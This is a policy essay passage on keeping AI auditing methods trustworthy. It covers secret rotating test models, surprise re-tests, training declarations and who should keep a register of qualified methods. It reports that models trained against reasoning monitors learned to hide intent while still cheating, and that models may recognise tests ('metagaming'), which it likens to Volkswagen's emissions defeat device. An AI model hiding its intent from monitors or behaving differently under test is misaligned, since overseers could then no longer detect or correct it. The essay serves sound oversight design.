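An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring* (2025), found that such pressure isn't always harmful. Including a reasoning monitor in the reward made agents more capable and better aligned when the pressure was light, but under strong pressure they learned to hide their intent and kept cheating. Less direct pressure can also make reasoning unfaithful. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* reports that a 2026 AISI study found this effect under a KL penalty, a common training term that discourages a model from drifting too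 far from its earlier version. A developer could apply one without thinking about reasoning.

The same could happen with the favouritism probe. If a developer trains the adviser until the probe's score falls, the training may have removed the preference, or may have moved it somewhere the probe doesn't read. An auditor can't tell which from the score alone. Developers should still be allowed to use good detection tools in training, since the tools might make models safer. But a method that influenced training should no longer count as independent evidence about that model unless it qualifies again on test models that have had the same training.

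### Volkswagen and the known test

A company that knows a test in advance can deliberately design its product to cheat on it, as Volkswagen did with its emissions software. According to EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, the software recognised the official laboratory test, which followed a published driving schedule, by tracking steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

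Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. More runs of the official test would not have exposed them. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them. It admitted the deception only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its next model year without an explanation.

A model may learn to recognise a test without anyone programming it to. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside its scenario, and has reported an increase in it across alignment tests, capability tests and games. Its researchers say metagaming isn't harmful in itself, but warn that it may not stay readable in the model's written reasoning. An auditor therefore can't rely on that reasoning to show whether the model has recognised the test.

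### Secret tests, declarations and surprise re-tests

Keeping the test models secret makes it harder to tune a method to them. Suppose a method's true detection rate is 70%. Its chance of finding all 29 planted preferences is about 0.003%. If 20 of the test models leak and the vendor tunes the method to find their preferences, the method has to find only the other nine without such tuning, and its chance of finding all 29 rises to 0.7⁹, or about 4%. If 25 leak, the chance is 24%.

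Rotating the test models limits the damage from a leak and can reveal one. Suppose a test uses 20 old models and nine new ones, and the method finds the preference in every old model but misses it in three of the new ones. If the two groups were equally difficult, all three misses would be among the new models only about 2% of the time. The tester should then suspect a leak, but should also check whether the new preferences are harder to find.

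The test models' training data is hard to keep secret when the audited model is closed. The test models have to share its architecture, so the tester may need to train them on the developer's servers, where the developer could see the data. A secure enclave could hide the data, if the developer can support training inside one. Otherwise the tester could use an open-weight model of the same design, or require the developer to separate the staff who run the servers from those who train the product, though this last option depends heavily on trust.

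Declarations address a different risk, that the developer used the method or its test data in training. The developer would list every reward, penalty, filter and monitor that affected training, including those meant for another purpose, and say whether the training data included any published test models or documents. Public disclosure schemes cover less. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, for example, gave Google a point for naming its web crawler and how websites can opt out, which doesn't cover training penalties. A developer can also make a wrong declaration in good faith, because a penalty can affect a model's reasoning by accident, as Google's did. Auditors should therefore check a sample of training configurations and logs against the declaration.

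Surprise re-tests can be much smaller than the original test. Suppose the tester plants preferences in ten fresh models and requires the method to find at least seven. A method that still finds 90% of planted preferences will pass 99% of the time, while one that has fallen to 50% will pass only 17% of the time. But a method that has slipped to 75% will still pass 78% of the time, so re-tests this small usually catch a collapse but often miss a gradual decline.

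The auditor should also re-test the product without warning. For the adviser, the auditor would check that the marketplace is running the audited release, then repeat the name-swap test through ordinary shopper accounts. Road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating in a similar way. Unannounced re-tests won't reliably find rare triggers, and a capable model might still recognise the test if the pair of kettles looks unnatural.

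### Secrecy and reproducibility

Outsiders can't easily check a secret test. The tester may have made a mistake, such as planting a preference that didn't take hold, and a vendor whose method failed has a fair interest in finding out. But publishing everything would let vendors tune their methods to the test, and could put descriptions of the test models into the training data of later AI models.

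A delayed release resolves much of this conflict. Before the test, the tester publishes the scoring code and a cryptographic fingerprint of each test model and of the answer key. The fingerprints reveal nothing useful, but they would not match if the tester later changed a model or an answer. A second laboratory, bound by confidentiality, repeats part of the test. When the tester retires the models, it gives them to researchers under an agreement that keeps them off the open web. The researchers can then check the models against the fingerprints.

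Secrecy should take priority while a set is in use, because a leaked set can't be made secret again, whereas outsiders can still repeat a test a year late. The vendor of a failed method should still be able to appeal, and the second laboratory should check the disputed cases.

### Who could keep the register

Every plausible keeper has a conflict of interest:

| Candidate | Main advantage | Conflict of interest |
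|---|---|---|
| Regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | Legal power to demand access and remove methods | Removing a method casts doubt on its own earlier decisions |
| Standards body | Established committees and procedures | Many members work for companies that the standard affects |
| Developers' joint organisation | Money and models | Members benefit from easy tests and from methods that suit their own designs |
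| Evaluation firm | Practical skill | It may sell a listed method or depend on developers for access and income |
| Government research institute | Expertise and public funding | It may rely on developers' cooperation, and its government may want them to succeed |
| University group | Less commercial pressure | Its researchers may have invented the methods |

These concerns already arise in practice. On 27 November 2026, the EU Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how standards bodies develop harmonised AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Evaluators also work closely with developers. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, has announced a pilot of embedded evaluations with OpenAI, and its paper *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has co-authors from OpenAI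 and Anthropic. Apollo states that the paper's research agenda and broader judgements belong to the Apollo authors. Such work is useful and may be the only way to study the best models, but Apollo would find it awkward to remove a method that OpenAI's audits depended on.

The safest arrangement is to divide the job among three bodies. The regulator should decide what goes on the register, because it answers to the public and can withhold approval. A separate tester, funded by a levy on developers instead of by individual clients, should hold the secret models and publish results. A board with members from industry and civil society could hear appeals. Its leadership could follow the model of the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which in November elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial views (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Anyone with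 a financial or professional stake in a method should stay out of decisions about it. The regulator will also need enough staff. The FAA's long gap in decisions occurred partly because the person who coordinated its reviews was moved to other work.

**Illustrative clause (the author's own wording):**

> The regulator shall keep a public register of qualified methods, with each method's version, claim, assumptions, validated range, test results, failed tests and expiry date. No entry shall last longer than 12 months without a new test. An auditor may use an unlisted method that passes the same test, and the regulator shall decide within 60 days of receiving the results whether to list it. If a change to the model or the method breaks a listed assumption, takes the audit outside the validated range, or shifts the method's reading by more than the standard's limit, the method shall qualify again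 before an auditor uses it on that model. An independent tester shall measure that shift from the last version that qualified. The developer shall declare every reward, penalty, filter and monitor that affected training. If a method influenced training, the auditor shall not treat its results as independent evidence about that model until the method qualifies on test models trained the same way. The independent tester shall keep current test models secret, replace some of them for every round, run re-tests without notice, and release retired test models to researchers for checking. Nobody with a stake in a method or a model shall take part in decisions about it.
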